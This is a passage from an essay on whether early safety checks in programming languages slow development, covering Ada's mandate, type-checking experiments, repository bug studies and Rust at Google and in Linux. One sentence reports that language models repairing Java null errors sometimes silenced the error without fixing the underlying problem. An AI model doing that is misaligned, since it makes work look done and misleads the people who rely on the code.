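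Even people who liked Ada opposed the requirement to use it. The Aerospace Industries Association told the committee that all its member companies had benefited greatly from Ada, including through lower error rates, but asked the department to end the mandate.

The National Research Council recommended keeping the requirement for "warfighting" software, such as weapon control, and spending about $15 million a year on Ada tools and training. Emmett Paige, the assistant secretary who had requested the review, favoured ending the mandate altogether. A Usenet post, *Ada mandate cancelled (Greg A would be proud)* (1997), reproduces an e-mail in which he called the mandate the "lone contentious point of resentment" in the department's software process, though the poster marked the news as unverified. Kempe (1997) quotes him as saying that Ada would compete better without the mandate. Keller found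 that defence suppliers were already applauding the move to end it.

In April 1997, Paige ended the need for waivers in *Use of the Ada Programming Language* and told managers to choose languages based on cost, risk and compatibility over a system's whole life. The department closed its Ada office the following year (Route Fifty, *It's curtains for the Ada Joint Program Office*, 1998).

### Hoare's warning, and his second opinion

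Hoare, Ada's best-known critic, was an advocate of early safety. In his 1980 Turing Award lecture, he defended bounds checks and asked his audience not to allow Ada "in its present state" into nuclear power stations, cruise missiles or early warning systems. He had advised the project since 1975 and thought it had sacrificed reliability and simplicity for a mass of features, some of them dangerous, exception handling in particular.

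He argued that a language can be too complicated to be safe, because nobody can write a wholly reliable compiler for it and programmers cannot understand all the ways its features interact. He urged the department to cut Ada down to a small subset, but the sponsors had ruled out subsets.

The lecture concerned a draft that the designers revised before the 1983 standard. In the discussion McKennot started, Eachus, who defends Ada, concedes that Hoare's criticisms of the 1980 version were valid but says most no longer applied to the standard. Another participant quotes Hoare's 1987 foreword to an Ada textbook. In it, Hoare praised the language's "many excellent structural features" and expected it to bring a rapid and widespread improvement in programming, but he still blamed the combination of so many complex features for the delay in producing good compilers.

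### Did safety hold Ada back?

By 1996, Ada made up less than 3% of the references to languages and tools in job advertisements in two large American newspapers, while C and C++ each made up more than 23%. The committee attributed this mostly to late and expensive tools, few university courses, a military image and a single sponsor, rather than to programmers rejecting Ada's strictness. Some firms may have chosen C or C++ even after their own technical evaluations favoured Ada, because the skills and components they needed were already available, a pattern Arthur described as lock-in.

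In the same advertisements, Java already accounted for 4% of the references, though it had been public for only about a year. Java checks array indexes and null references as Ada does, and adds garbage collection. Run-time checks alone evidently did not stop a language from spreading quickly in the 1990s. But Java benefited from free tools and excitement about the web, and it was aimed at different work from Ada, so its spread is weaker evidence about programmers of embedded systems, who had tighter limits on speed and memory.

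Safety checking caused some of Ada's delay. Zeigler, who admired Ada, writes that for several years the extra information in Ada programs was a burden on toolmakers, whose compilers had to process and check it all. Much of the rest of the delay came from features such as built-in parallel processing, which would have made Ada hard to compile even without bounds checks. The records don't show how much of the delay came from each. Hoare's small ALGOL compiler had bounds checks from its first release, which suggests that checking array indexes was relatively easy.

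Hoare's subset eventually appeared as SPARK. It leaves out parts of Ada that are hard to analyse, so that tools can prove, before a program runs, that errors such as an out-of-range index will never occur. In the 2002 discussion, Peter Amey says that the lecture influenced the decision to create SPARK, and credits Ada's designers with making such a subset possible.

Ada survives mainly in the kind of work its sponsors intended it for. Route Fifty's *The return of Ada* (2008) describes an American air traffic control system of more than 1.2 million lines that Lockheed Martin delivered early and under budget, after government auditors had classed it as high-risk. Hackaday's *Why Ada Is The Language You Want To Be Programming Your Systems* (2019) lists avionics, satellites and the Ariane rockets among its uses. In these fields, software failures often directly harm the organisation that bought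 the software, so it has a reason to pay for checks.

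## Controlled experiments and repository studies

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the checks from the other influences in the Ada records, but they can run an experiment that times programmers on the same task with and without a particular check. They have done this with type checking, which is related to safety but not identical to it.

A type specifies what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or text. In a statically typed language, the compiler checks types before the program runs, while a dynamically typed language checks them as the program runs and usually doesn't require programmers to declare them.

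### How well type checking stands in for safety

Substituting experiments on types works best for null safety, because distinguishing references that may be null is itself a form of type checking. It works less well for bounds checks. These happen at run time and require no extra declarations, so experiments on types probably overstate how much work they add for programmers. The experiments also don't measure how much bounds checks slow programs. For Rust, they probably understate the added work, because its compiler also enforces rules on memory ownership.

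Many of these studies also compare two memory-safe languages. JavaScript, for example, is memory-safe with or without added types. Such studies test whether finding mistakes earlier saves time, but they cannot measure the harm from attacks that memory safety prevents. In C, type errors can be more dangerous, because a function that receives a number instead of a pointer will treat the number as an address.

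Passing a type checker does not guarantee that a program is free of type errors either. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with types, allows some values at run time that do not match their declared types. Even Rust's compiler sometimes accepts programs it should reject, and *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (2026) found that most of the faults that cause this persist across several versions.

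### Adding one check to C

In an unpublished experiment at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1978, a compiler sent a programmer's type errors to a secret file instead of showing them to him. By the time he saw them, he had already found and fixed every mistake himself. He thought the messages would hardly have helped with that program, which was all his own work, but estimated that they would have halved the development time of another program, which used a complicated library.

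Prechelt and Tichy (1998), in *A Controlled Experiment to Assess the Benefits of Procedure Argument Type Checking*, recount this story and then test the idea properly. They compared the original version of C, known as K&R C, with the later ANSI C, whose compiler checks that each function call supplies the right number and types of values. Suppose a function expects a piece of text and then a width:

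```c
draw_label(80, "Quit");   /* the two values are in the wrong order */
```

An ANSI C compiler reports the mistake. A K&R compiler accepts the call, and the function looks for its text at memory address 80.

The analysis covered 34 people, mostly doctoral students in computer science, with ten years of programming experience on average. Each wrote two small programs with windows and buttons, one in each version of C, in random order. One program inverted a matrix and the other displayed files. Participants started from skeleton code with comments describing the missing statements. Nearly all of these statements were calls to a library few participants knew. The computer saved the code each time they compiled it, so the researchers could see when each mistake appeared and disappeared.

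| Median result | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to finish the first program | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Hours to finish the second program | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Total hours that mistakes in using the library remained, per program | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Mistakes left in the finished program | 2 | 1 |

The check saved no time on the first program, while participants were still learning the library's basic concepts. On the second program, it cut the median time by about 30%. Participants made mistakes using the library at a similar rate with and without the check, but removed them sooner with it. Serious mistakes that the check could not detect were about as common with it as without it, which is good evidence that the check itself caused the improvement.

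The size of the benefit is less certain, because the design favoured the check. Prechelt and Tichy chose tasks that would produce few other kinds of mistake, and they adapted the library so that the compiler could check more of its calls. They also wrote the library's declarations in advance, so participants got the benefit of the declarations without writing them.

### When types slowed programmers down

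Stefan Hanenberg, a German software researcher, obtained a less favourable result in 2010. He created a small language, Purity, with a statically typed version and a dynamically typed one. According to Wadler (2011), in *An experiment about static and dynamic type systems*, 24 people used the static version and 25 the dynamic one. They had 27 hours to write a scanner, which divides text into words and symbols, and a parser, which works out how these fit together.

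It Will Never Work in Theory's *An Experiment About Static and Dynamic Type Systems* (2012) reports that the group using dynamic typing finished a scanner in an average of 5.2 hours, significantly faster than the group using static typing. The quality of the final programs did not differ significantly. This is evidence that static checking can slow people down at first without a visible gain in quality. However, the participants were writing a small program in a new language, so types had little chance to help them understand a large body of existing code.

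In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Static Type Systems* (2012), Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues gave 27 people five tasks using an unfamiliar library whose only documentation was its source code. Participants finished three tasks faster with static types and the other two faster with dynamic types. Endrikat, Hanenberg, Robbes and Stefik then tested the effect of written documentation, in a study covered in UC San Diego's course slides, *Discussion*. Static types again helped, and they helped more when programmers also had documentation.

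It Will Never Work in Theory's *To Type or Not to Type* (2021) cites a 2015 experiment that apparently ruled out editing tools as the source of the benefit. These tools can use types to suggest how to complete a line of code.

These results suggest that types help most when programmers depend on code they did not write. That would favour adding checks early, because other people's code accumulates as a language spreads. But the pattern has exceptions, including two of Mayer's five tasks. *Type Systems And Programmers*, a 2015 thesis comparing typed and untyped libraries in Dart, was inconclusive.

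Differences between people also make small effects hard to measure. The Shape of Code's *evidence for the benefits of strong typing where is it* (2014) reviews a 1970s experiment in which participants wrote the same program in a typed and an untyped language. Language had about half as much effect as the order in which participants used the two languages, and both effects were small compared with the differences between individuals. The typed language also had built-in support for text, which the task required, so the small language effect may have had little to do with type checking.

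Even 27 hours is a tiny part of the life of a successful program. Hanenberg, Kleinschmager and colleagues (2013) set maintenance tasks in a laboratory for *An empirical study on the impact of static typing on software maintainability*, after finding little existing evidence for the common claim that types make software easier to maintain. But a laboratory study cannot reproduce the years of staff turnover and changing requirements that Zeigler's records cover.

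### Model railways in C and Ada

*Subtract C, Add Ada* (McCormick, 1995) describes a course at the State University of New York at Plattsburgh in which teams of three or four students spent a semester writing software to control a large model railway. To succeed, a team had to run several trains without collisions, let a person drive at least one of them, and handle faults such as stuck points. A typical project had about 15,000 lines of code.

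For the first five years the students used C, and no team finished, even after McCormick began supplying more than half of the code. Then he switched to Ada. He expected a disaster because he had not yet written the usual supporting code, but about half the teams finished in the first year. Later, with a little supporting code, about 75% finished.

The difference is very large, but the comparison is weak. The change of language coincided with new computers, which were faster and broke down less often. The students had previously learned Pascal or Modula-2, which are both more like Ada than like C. McCormick had also taught the course for several years by then, and he later wrote two textbooks based on Ada.

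He first suspected that C's primitive tools for running several tasks at once had caused the failures. After reading the teams' code and diaries, he gave more weight to Ada's strict types and limits on numeric values. The projects don't show how much each feature contributed, but beginners were able to deliver a fairly large program in a strict language within a semester. This is evidence against the idea that strictness always causes a long initial delay.

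### Learning and using Rust

Rust's compiler rejects more programs than the type checkers in these experiments, so its effect on development time needs separate measurement. *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors* (2025) describes a study of one source of difficulty, trait errors. A trait is a set of operations that a type must provide before certain code can use it. When a type lacks a required trait, the programmer may have to trace a long chain of requirements to find out why.

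The researchers built a tool called Argus to help with this and tested it with 25 people in September and October 2024. Each participant received four tasks drawn at random from a set of seven. The researchers created one task by taking a working example for Bevy, a game engine, and removing a wrapper that the compiler required around one value.

Such studies can show how better tools might reduce the time people lose to a strict compiler. Every task in this one was in Rust, so it cannot show whether the same people would have worked faster in C++. The researchers also recruited through a mailing list for Rust learners and two online Rust communities, which would tend to miss people who had tried the language and given up, the group that matters most for estimating how much effort adoption takes. Google's delivery data allow a more direct comparison between Rust and C++.

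Results from human programmers may not apply to coding agents. An agent can read an error message and try again without losing patience, so a strict compiler might slow it down less than it slows a person. But the agent might silence the error without solving the underlying problem, as language models sometimes did when Karimipour and colleagues had them repair null errors in Java. A fair test of agents in safer and less safe languages would therefore have to examine the finished programs as well as measure the time taken.

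### Bugs that a type checker would have caught

Repository studies use the recorded history of real projects instead of artificial laboratory tasks. Gao, Bird and Barr, in *To Type or Not to Type* (2017), randomly sampled 400 fixed bugs from public JavaScript projects. They restored the code as it was just before each fix and added type declarations around the faulty part. They then ran two type checkers, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript, to see whether either reported the bug.

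Each checker detected 60 of the 400 bugs, or 15%, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Most of the undetected bugs came from code that did the wrong thing with values of the right type. For example, an ordinary type checker could not detect that code charged for delivery on large orders when the shop meant to charge only on small ones.

The result on null checking is the most relevant to early safety. TypeScript gained strict null checking during the study, which raised the number of bugs it could detect from 38 to 60. Null checking therefore accounted for more than a third of the bugs TypeScript caught.

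The 15% figure could understate the benefit of types, because it covers only bugs that programmers had already shared with others, often after testing and review. It excludes the many mistakes that a checker would have caught within minutes of their being made. The figure could also overstate the benefit, because Gao and colleagues knew where each bug was and how programmers had fixed it, and they assumed that a team using types would declare them thoroughly and respond to every error.

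"To Type or Not to Type" estimated that detecting a bug took about two extra symbols or words of type information, assuming the rest of the project already had types. It quotes an engineering manager at Microsoft who said that a change which removed 10% of bugs would be "a no-brainer" unless it did something like double development time. The study did not measure development time, so it does not show whether adding types would meet that condition.

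### Counting bug fixes on GitHub

Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, tried to compare languages directly. They collected about 1.5 million commits, or recorded changes, from 729 projects in 17 languages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted a commit as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "bug", "fix" or "error". Then they estimated the effect of each language with a model of this form:

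```
log(expected bug fixes) = baseline
                        + effects of commits, age, size and developers
                        + effect of the language
```

The estimated effect of C++ was 0.23. If a project in an average language had four bug fixes, a similar project in C++ would have 4 × e^0.23 = 5.0. For Haskell, a language with strict static types, the effect was −0.23, so a similar project would have 3.2 bug fixes. Eleven of the 17 languages differed significantly from the average.

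Ray and colleagues stressed that language explained less than 1% of the variation in their model, and warned that even this might reflect the kinds of people who choose each language. Many readers still took the results as proof that some languages cause more bugs.

*On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality* (Berger, Hollenbeck et al., 2019) then re-examined the data and found serious errors. The original study had counted some translation files as TypeScript because their names also ended in `.ts`, so its TypeScript history began years before the language existed. It included 18 bitcoin-related projects, many of them partial copies of each other. Its search for bug fixes matched the word "infix" because it contains "fix". Independent programmers examined a sample of 400 commits and judged that 36% of those labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes.

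Testing many languages at once also makes false positives more likely. If language had no effect, 16 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of producing at least one false positive. After correcting for this and for the wrong labels, Berger and colleagues found significant differences for only four languages. The effect of C++ fell to 0.16, which lowers the 5.0 bug fixes in the example to 4.7. C no longer differed significantly from the average.

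Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019), in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019*, replied that the reanalysis had largely confirmed their work and that its correction for multiple tests was too strict. They have a point about the correction, since with a milder one and a 5% threshold, the reanalysis still shows significant differences for seven languages, including C. But that calculation treats all the bug labels as correct, and some were wrong. Berger and colleagues responded in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* (2019). *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021) analysed the same data with different statistical methods and emphasized the influence of individual projects' characteristics.

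Both sides accept that the effects are small and that the true effect may be zero, which is a good reason not to cite the study as evidence that safer languages reduce bugs overall. The small effects are much weaker evidence that safety checks don't work, because the original study classified only about 5% of bug fixes as memory errors. A language that prevented all of these would reduce the total by about 5%, roughly the model's standard error for a single language. The share was probably higher in C, but noisy labels would still make the difference hard to detect.

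Ray and colleagues examined memory errors separately and found more of them in languages where programmers manage memory by hand. Java was the only garbage-collected language with an unusually high number, perhaps because the study's search terms for memory errors included "null pointer". Berger and colleagues could not repeat this part of the analysis because the data they received contained fewer than half as many memory errors as the original study reported. The method also gives every bug fix the same weight, whether it corrects a misplaced button or a buffer overflow that lets an attacker take over a machine.

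## Rust in production: delivery speed and defects in new code

Google's Android engineers write new operating-system code in both C++ and Rust, and their review system records what happens to each change. These records cover a longer period than any laboratory experiment, and a more relevant pair of languages. Rust can do the low-level work of C and C++, but programmers have to satisfy an unusually strict compiler, so if early safety slows them down anywhere, it should do so here.

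### Ownership and borrowing

In Rust, every value has exactly one owner, usually a variable, and the program releases the value's memory when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value by holding a reference to it. Any number of borrowers may read a value at the same time, but a borrower that may change it must be the only one. No borrow may outlast the owner.

The compiler rejects this program:

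```rust
let mut queue = vec![10, 20, 30];  // queue owns a list
let first = &queue[0];             // first borrows from the list
queue.push(40);                    // error: the list is still on loan
println!("{first}");               // the loan lasts until this line
```

The first line reserves a block of memory for three numbers, and `first` holds the address of the first one. If the block has no room for a fourth number, adding one moves the list to a larger block and releases the old one. `first` then points at released memory, so the last line is a use after free. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and its output depends on what has happened to the old block.

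Rust's compiler rejects the program because `push` needs to change `queue` while `first` is still borrowing from it. That borrow is still active because the last line uses `first`, and Rust requires a borrow that can change a value to be the only one. The compiler applies this rule without checking whether the list will move. If the programmer prints the number before adding the new one, the borrow ends before `push` is called and the program compiles.

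The compiler applies these rules before the program starts, so they add nothing to the run time, though the index in `queue[0]` still gets an ordinary bounds check. The programmer has to do extra work to satisfy them, even when the code is harmless. If the list had spare room, nothing would move, but the compiler would still reject the program. Swapping two lines is easy, but a design in which objects refer to each other in a circle may need rethinking from the start.

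The same rules prevent some errors unrelated to released memory. Klabnik, in *Memory Safety is a Red Herring*, gives the example of changing a list while looping through it. In C++ this is undefined behaviour, in Ruby the loop may silently skip elements, and in Rust the program does not compile. The rules also prevent most data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes to it.

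Rust's `unsafe` blocks are for work such as calling a C function or controlling hardware. They allow a few extra operations, including following a bare address as in C. The ordinary checks still apply, so putting the example above in an `unsafe` block would not make it compile. The programmer must ensure that no safe code elsewhere can cause a memory error by using the block. Klabnik, who has worked with Rust for over a decade, thinks the main benefit of marking off unsafe code is that programmers know where to look first for the cause of a memory error.

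### When the ideas became available

C's designers could not have used these ideas in 1972 because they were published later. The logician Jean-Yves Girard published linear logic, the mathematics of resources that can be used only once, in 1987, and Philip Wadler brought it to programming languages in 1990. In 1994, Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin described regions, which let a compiler decide when to release whole groups of values together. Cyclone, a safe dialect of C from AT&T and Cornell University, applied regions to C-style pointers in 2002. Rust's first stable release came in 2015.

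With what was known at the time, Ritchie's group could have addressed one of C's two main memory problems, out-of-bounds array access, by keeping array lengths. Protecting against the other, stale pointers, would have required extra work at run time on a very small machine, because nobody yet knew how to make the compiler do that work.

This excuse stops applying by about 2002, because after Cyclone the missing pieces were mostly engineering: a fast compiler, libraries, and enough programmers who knew the language.

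### Google's delivery records

Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, compared the outcomes of Rust and C++ changes at Google between 2023 and 2025. He counted only changes by Android's own platform developers, most of them Google engineers, and excluded code from suppliers and outside projects. Many of these developers worked in both languages. He sorted the changes into four sizes and compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size. Rust does slightly more per line than C++, so this comparison favours C++.

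By 2025 Android's developers were adding slightly more Rust than C++, after subtracting deleted lines, so neither group of changes was small. The results favoured Rust on every measure:

- Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions before reviewers accepted them.
- They spent about 25% less time in review.
- For medium and large changes, the rollback rate (the share of changes that engineers withdrew after accepting them) was about a quarter of the C++ rate.

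Vander Stoep considers the last result, the lower rollback rate, the most important, and he has a good argument. A rollback means redoing and re-reviewing the work, and it can delay other teams. But his charts have no units, so nobody outside Google can tell how much time this saves. For example, if engineers rolled back 4% of C++ changes and 1% of Rust changes, Rust would avoid three rollbacks per hundred changes, but at rates of 0.4% and 0.1% it would avoid only three per thousand.

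The bigger gap is that Vander Stoep has no figures for the time spent writing code before review. Review starts when a programmer submits a change, after they have fixed the errors the compiler reports. Rust could therefore move work from the reviewer to the author, who would fix problems that a C++ reviewer would have caught. Suppose a C++ change takes 80 hours to write and 20 to review. Cutting review by a quarter saves 5 hours, so if the Rust version takes more than 85 hours to write, it finishes later. Vander Stoep cites a 2022 survey in which Google's engineers found Rust easier to review and more likely to be correct, but those are also judgements about finished code.

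Rollbacks don't have this problem, since a change that fails after acceptance costs time whoever wrote it.

Review times also shifted sharply in Rust's favour between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to growing expertise. That explanation fits Prechelt and Tichy's experiment, where type checking saved time only on the second program.

### One flaw in five million lines

Android has roughly five million lines of Rust. By November 2025, its engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which they fixed before release. Unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library, could run past the end of a buffer. An attacker could not have exploited this on a phone with Android's default memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with inaccessible pages. An overflow from one of these blocks crashes the program instead of corrupting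 its data.

Vander Stoep compares this with the historical record for Android's C and C++:

```
Rust:       1 flaw / 5 million lines = 0.2 per million lines
C and C++:  about 1,000 per million lines
```

That is a ratio of 5,000, which he rounds down to "more than 1000x". A rate based on one flaw is very uncertain. If flaws occur at random, finding exactly one is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true average anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6. The density would then be between 0.005 and 1.1 per million lines, and the C and C++ figure would be between 900 and 200,000 times higher.

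This range accounts only for chance, which is probably not the main source of error. The Rust figure excludes undiscovered flaws, and attackers and researchers have been searching Android's C and C++ for much longer, which could make Rust look safer than it is. The age of the code could have the opposite effect. People find and fix flaws over time, so the newer Rust code should contain more undiscovered flaws than old code does, and testing should be finding them. A fair comparison would use C++ that Android's developers wrote in the same years and searched equally hard. Vander Stoep does not report one, and he gives no calculation for the figure of 1,000.

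We can still ask how wrong the count would have to be for Rust's advantage to disappear. The last row of this table covers the common objection that unsafe Rust is as dangerous as C. About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside `unsafe` blocks. At the C and C++ rate, those lines would contain 200 flaws.

| Assumption | Flaws in 5 million lines | Per million lines | C and C++ rate is higher by a factor of |
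|---|---|---|---|
| The known flaw is the only one | 1 | 0.2 | 5,000 |
| Upper end of the 95% range | 5.6 | 1.1 | 900 |
| Engineers have found 1% of the flaws | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| Every unsafe line is as risky as a line of C | 200 | 40 | 25 |

Even in the most pessimistic row, Rust has a small fraction of the memory flaws. A counting error is unlikely to reverse this result, though the true factor could be in the tens or in the thousands. Ada's advantage at Verdix was much smaller, about half as many fixes per feature, but that figure covered all faults, most of which have nothing to do with memory.

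### Who wrote the Rust, and which parts

The delivery figures are easier to attribute to something other than Rust, because nobody assigned the languages at random. The engineers who took up Rust first may have been unusually keen or skilled. Vander Stoep says the Rust and C++ groups overlap, but he doesn't compare the same people's work in each language, which would be the obvious check. If the early adopters were the whole explanation, though, Rust's advantage should have shrunk as other engineers took it up. Instead, its rollback rate kept falling as it overtook C++, which is fairly good evidence against this explanation.

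The choice of components is harder to dismiss as an explanation for Rust's advantage. A new Rust component has a fresh design, and little else depends on it yet. A C++ change of the same size may touch a module that hundreds of others rely on, which makes it more likely to break one of them. Sorting changes by size doesn't correct for this. In the Verdix records, Ada's advantage shrank when Zeigler compared only the most demanding directories. A similar correction might substantially reduce the fourfold gap in rollbacks, and it could remove the smaller gaps in revisions and review time.

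Comparisons of vulnerabilities may be biased against Rust because of the components it is used in. Google has been putting it into firmware and into the parts of the Chromium browser that read images, fonts and other data from the web. Memory errors do the most harm in these components, and attackers look there first.

Vander Stoep is also reporting on his own organisation's policy, and a company is more likely to publish figures like these when they are flattering. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. The safest reading is that Rust does not noticeably delay experienced engineers at Google once they have submitted their work, and probably saves them some trouble afterwards. The figures do not show whether the same holds for a small company with no Rust experts.

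### The case against Rust at a startup

Matt Welsh, a former Google engineer who was then running an AI startup, thought Rust was a poor fit for most startups. His October 2022 blog post on using Rust at a startup had caused a stir, and he explained his view in an interview with Farrow for the computing association USENIX. Startups have to move quickly, he argued, and few job candidates knew Rust. New hires could pick up Kotlin or Swift easily because both resemble older languages, but Rust's ownership rules were unlike anything most of them had seen. Immature libraries added to what he called a "heavy tax". He accepted that a Rust program that compiles is probably correct, and he would have made an exception for software on a space station or in a surgical robot.

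Welsh relies on experience rather than measurements, and his reasoning is sound but incomplete. Most startups fail, so the earlier argument about designs that do not survive applies to them. But his customers might have weighed the errors differently, since they would bear some of the harm.

A 2019 Microsoft post repeats an observation by Jeremy Fitzhardinge of Facebook that experienced C and C++ developers became comfortable with Rust in about four weeks and fairly fluent in eight. The post also describes a complete novice who wrote more than 1,000 lines of good Rust in three days at a company event, though with an experienced Rust developer on the team. Eight weeks is about 15% of a working year. A company that keeps its engineers for five years can easily absorb that, but it would be harder for a startup with a year's money and nobody to ask for help.

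Slow compilation is the other long-standing complaint about Rust. In a 2025 survey by the Rust project, about 45% of respondents who had stopped using Rust cited long compile times as one reason. Respondents volunteered, so the share among all former users may differ. Safety accounts for only part of this delay. The compiler usually spends a small share of its time checking the borrowing rules and much of the rest generating fast machine code.

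Some teams have chosen a language other than Rust to finish sooner. In March 2025 Microsoft announced that it was moving the TypeScript compiler to Go, which has garbage collection. The old compiler relied on garbage collection and had many circular references between objects. The team could translate it into Go more or less function by function, while moving to Rust would have required a redesign.

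But Go is also close to memory-safe, as are Kotlin and Swift, which Welsh mentions. Klabnik notes, though, that data races in Go can still cause serious trouble. These cases are therefore evidence only against requiring memory safety without a garbage collector, which is a demanding combination. Klabnik similarly attributes much of Rust's complexity to its attempt to be safe, very fast and usable at the lowest levels of a system all at once. Programmers moving to new languages without memory safety would be clearer evidence that safety itself is too burdensome. When Klabnik wrote, he could name only one such language that was growing in popularity, Zig, and even its designers have done a lot to reduce memory errors.

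### Rust in the Linux kernel

The kernel is the central part of an operating system and manages memory and hardware for all other software. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, almost all of it in C. In 2020, developers started a project to write parts of the kernel in Rust, and Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, accepted the first Rust support code as an experiment in version 6.1.

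Kernel developers could write new code in a safe language, but it had to work with an enormous amount of old code. A driver is the part of the kernel that controls one kind of device. A Rust driver reaches the rest of the kernel through wrappers, which present C functions in a form the Rust compiler can check, and somebody has to write each wrapper first. *XRust* (Xu, Ze and colleagues, 2026) reports 50,703 lines of Rust in the kernel in September 2026, excluding copied libraries. Drivers made up 19,726 of these lines, up from 95 in early 2024. Most of the remaining 60% was wrappers and other supporting code.

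Tyr, a Rust driver for an Arm-designed graphics chip, shows the effect on speed. The chip already had a working C driver, so Tyr's developers knew how to control the hardware and only had to do it again in Rust. According to Collabora's *Upstreaming Tyr* (2026), the first version went into the kernel in November 2025 and could switch the chip on, identify it and shut it down. A year later, in kernel version 7.3, the driver could start the chip's built-in controller, which it must do before it can draw anything. In between, developers had to finish wrappers for three parts of the kernel's graphics memory system that a C driver would have called directly. Tyr has been slow to develop, but later Rust drivers should arrive faster because they can reuse the wrappers.

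The worst quarrels were also about the wrappers. A kernel developer may change an internal function at any time but must then fix all the code that uses it. If some of that code is in Rust, somebody has to know Rust. In early 2025 Christoph Hellwig, who maintained the code that gives devices direct access to memory, refused a Rust wrapper for it, arguing that a second language would make the kernel harder to maintain. That February, LWN readers argued about whether such refusals had any technical grounds. Hellwig's complaint about the extra work was reasonable, because the people who would have to do it were not the people who wanted Rust. Version 6.15 still included the wrapper, and *Rust for Linux* (Ojeda, 2025) lists it among that release's additions.

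LWN's *Leading items* reports that in December 2025 Miguel Ojeda, who leads the Rust for Linux project, asked the kernel's senior maintainers whether Rust was still an experiment, and they agreed that it was not. Millions of Android phones were already running kernels that included Rust, and the amount of Rust had grown about fivefold in a year. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, said that drivers in Rust were proving far safer than those in C. Dave Airlie, who is responsible for graphics, thought his part of the kernel was "about a year away" from refusing new drivers in C, but he wanted another year or two before anything in the kernel's core depended on Rust. Rust also still did not work on some of the rarer processors that Linux supports.

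The tools were also unfinished. Ojeda hoped that within a year Linux would stop relying on experimental features of Rust, which the language's developers may still change. According to the Rust Project's 2026 roadmap, *Rust for Linux*, the kernel still uses them. The kernel developers' list of wanted language improvements has grown from one item to thirteen in two years, and people are working on most of them, according to the Rust Foundation's *Rust Program Manager Updates* (2026). Smaller problems also continue, including one over how to format Rust code, which Brown (2026) describes in *Zack's Kernel News*.

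### A memory error in the new Binder driver

Kroah-Hartman also reported in December 2025 that nobody had yet registered a vulnerability in the kernel's Rust code. The first was registered before the end of the year. Xu and colleagues explain the flaw, which was in the Rust version of Binder, a system that passes messages between Android programs. Binder keeps a list of requests to be notified when a program dies. One operation moved the whole list to a temporary place and released the lock that protected it. A second operation could then remove an entry, because the code relied on the entry being either in the original list, under the lock, or in no list at all. If both operations changed the same links at once, the list became corrupted.

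The Rust compiler had not checked the assumption because the removal was in an `unsafe` block. If the five million lines had included Binder, this second flaw would have doubled the estimated density to 0.4 per million.

A related kind of error can occur without any unsafe code. Suppose that at most one of two settings may be on. One thread takes the lock, sees that both are off, and releases it. A second thread then takes the lock and turns on one setting. When the first thread takes the lock again, it turns on the other. Both settings are now on, even though each thread held the lock whenever it read or changed them. Xu and colleagues built a tool to look for such errors. It runs two operations one after the other, in both orders, then interleaves them and reports any interleaved result that matches neither order. In 1,654 tests of ten Rust drivers, it found two new errors, and the kernel's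 maintainers have accepted a fix for one.

C drivers have errors like this too, so these errors are no argument for going back to C. They do limit what anyone can expect from Rust. Campos Ortiz (2026) reports in *Linus Torvalds, creador de Linux, advierte sobre los límites de Rust* that in late 2026 Torvalds acknowledged Rust's advantages over C. But he warned people not to assume that Rust can fix every error, because it can't prevent mistakes of logic.

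### Microsoft's slower change

Adopting Rust can be slow even when a company's leaders favour it, as it was at Microsoft. Microsoft engineers were publicly praising Rust by 2019. In September 2022 Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of its cloud business, called for an end to new projects in C and C++ wherever a garbage collector is unsuitable. Thurrott's *Russinovich* reports that Rust code has since gone live in the Windows kernel, and that Microsoft later extended Rust to drivers.

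In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, wrote that he wanted to remove every line of C and C++ from the company by 2030 with the help of AI. After a public outcry, Microsoft told Windows Latest that it had no such plans (*Microsoft denies rewriting Windows 11 using AI*, 2025), and Hunt explained that his team was doing research. By late 2026 Microsoft had made a more modest change. *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, its guest post for the Rust Foundation, announces that the company's own teams now get the same standard of tools and support for Rust as for its other main languages, which still include C++.

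## The cost of repairing existing C and C++ code

Better support for Rust helps Microsoft's engineers with new code, but it doesn't repair the C and C++ already in Windows. Other companies have the same problem. Google (2025) estimates that it has roughly a billion lines of C++ and roughly 10,000 C++ developers, or about 100,000 lines per developer. If each developer rewrote 100 lines per working day and did nothing else, the job would take about four years. At $1,000 a line, the industry estimate that Watson and colleagues repeated, it would cost about a trillion dollars.

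In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. A year later, Chromium's developers found the same share among their browser's serious security flaws. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) still gives 70% as the industry norm, but in Android the share fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep reports that it dropped below 20% in 2025. Android's yearly count of memory flaws also fell, apart from a small rise in 2023, and Google projected 36 for 2024. The share therefore didn't fall only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

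Google had achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, and most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages at that point. Google has also added checks to old C++, and researchers have been making it much cheaper to translate old code into Rust.

### Bounds checks for library types

Hardening makes existing unsafe code fail safely without a rewrite. It is easiest where the program already has the information that a check needs. A C++ vector, for example, is a list type from the standard library, and unlike a C array it stores its own length:

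```cpp
std::vector<int> marks = {10, 20, 30};
int a = marks[3];         // hardened library: the program stops here
int* p = marks.data();    // p holds only an address
int b = p[3];             // still unchecked: reads past the end
```

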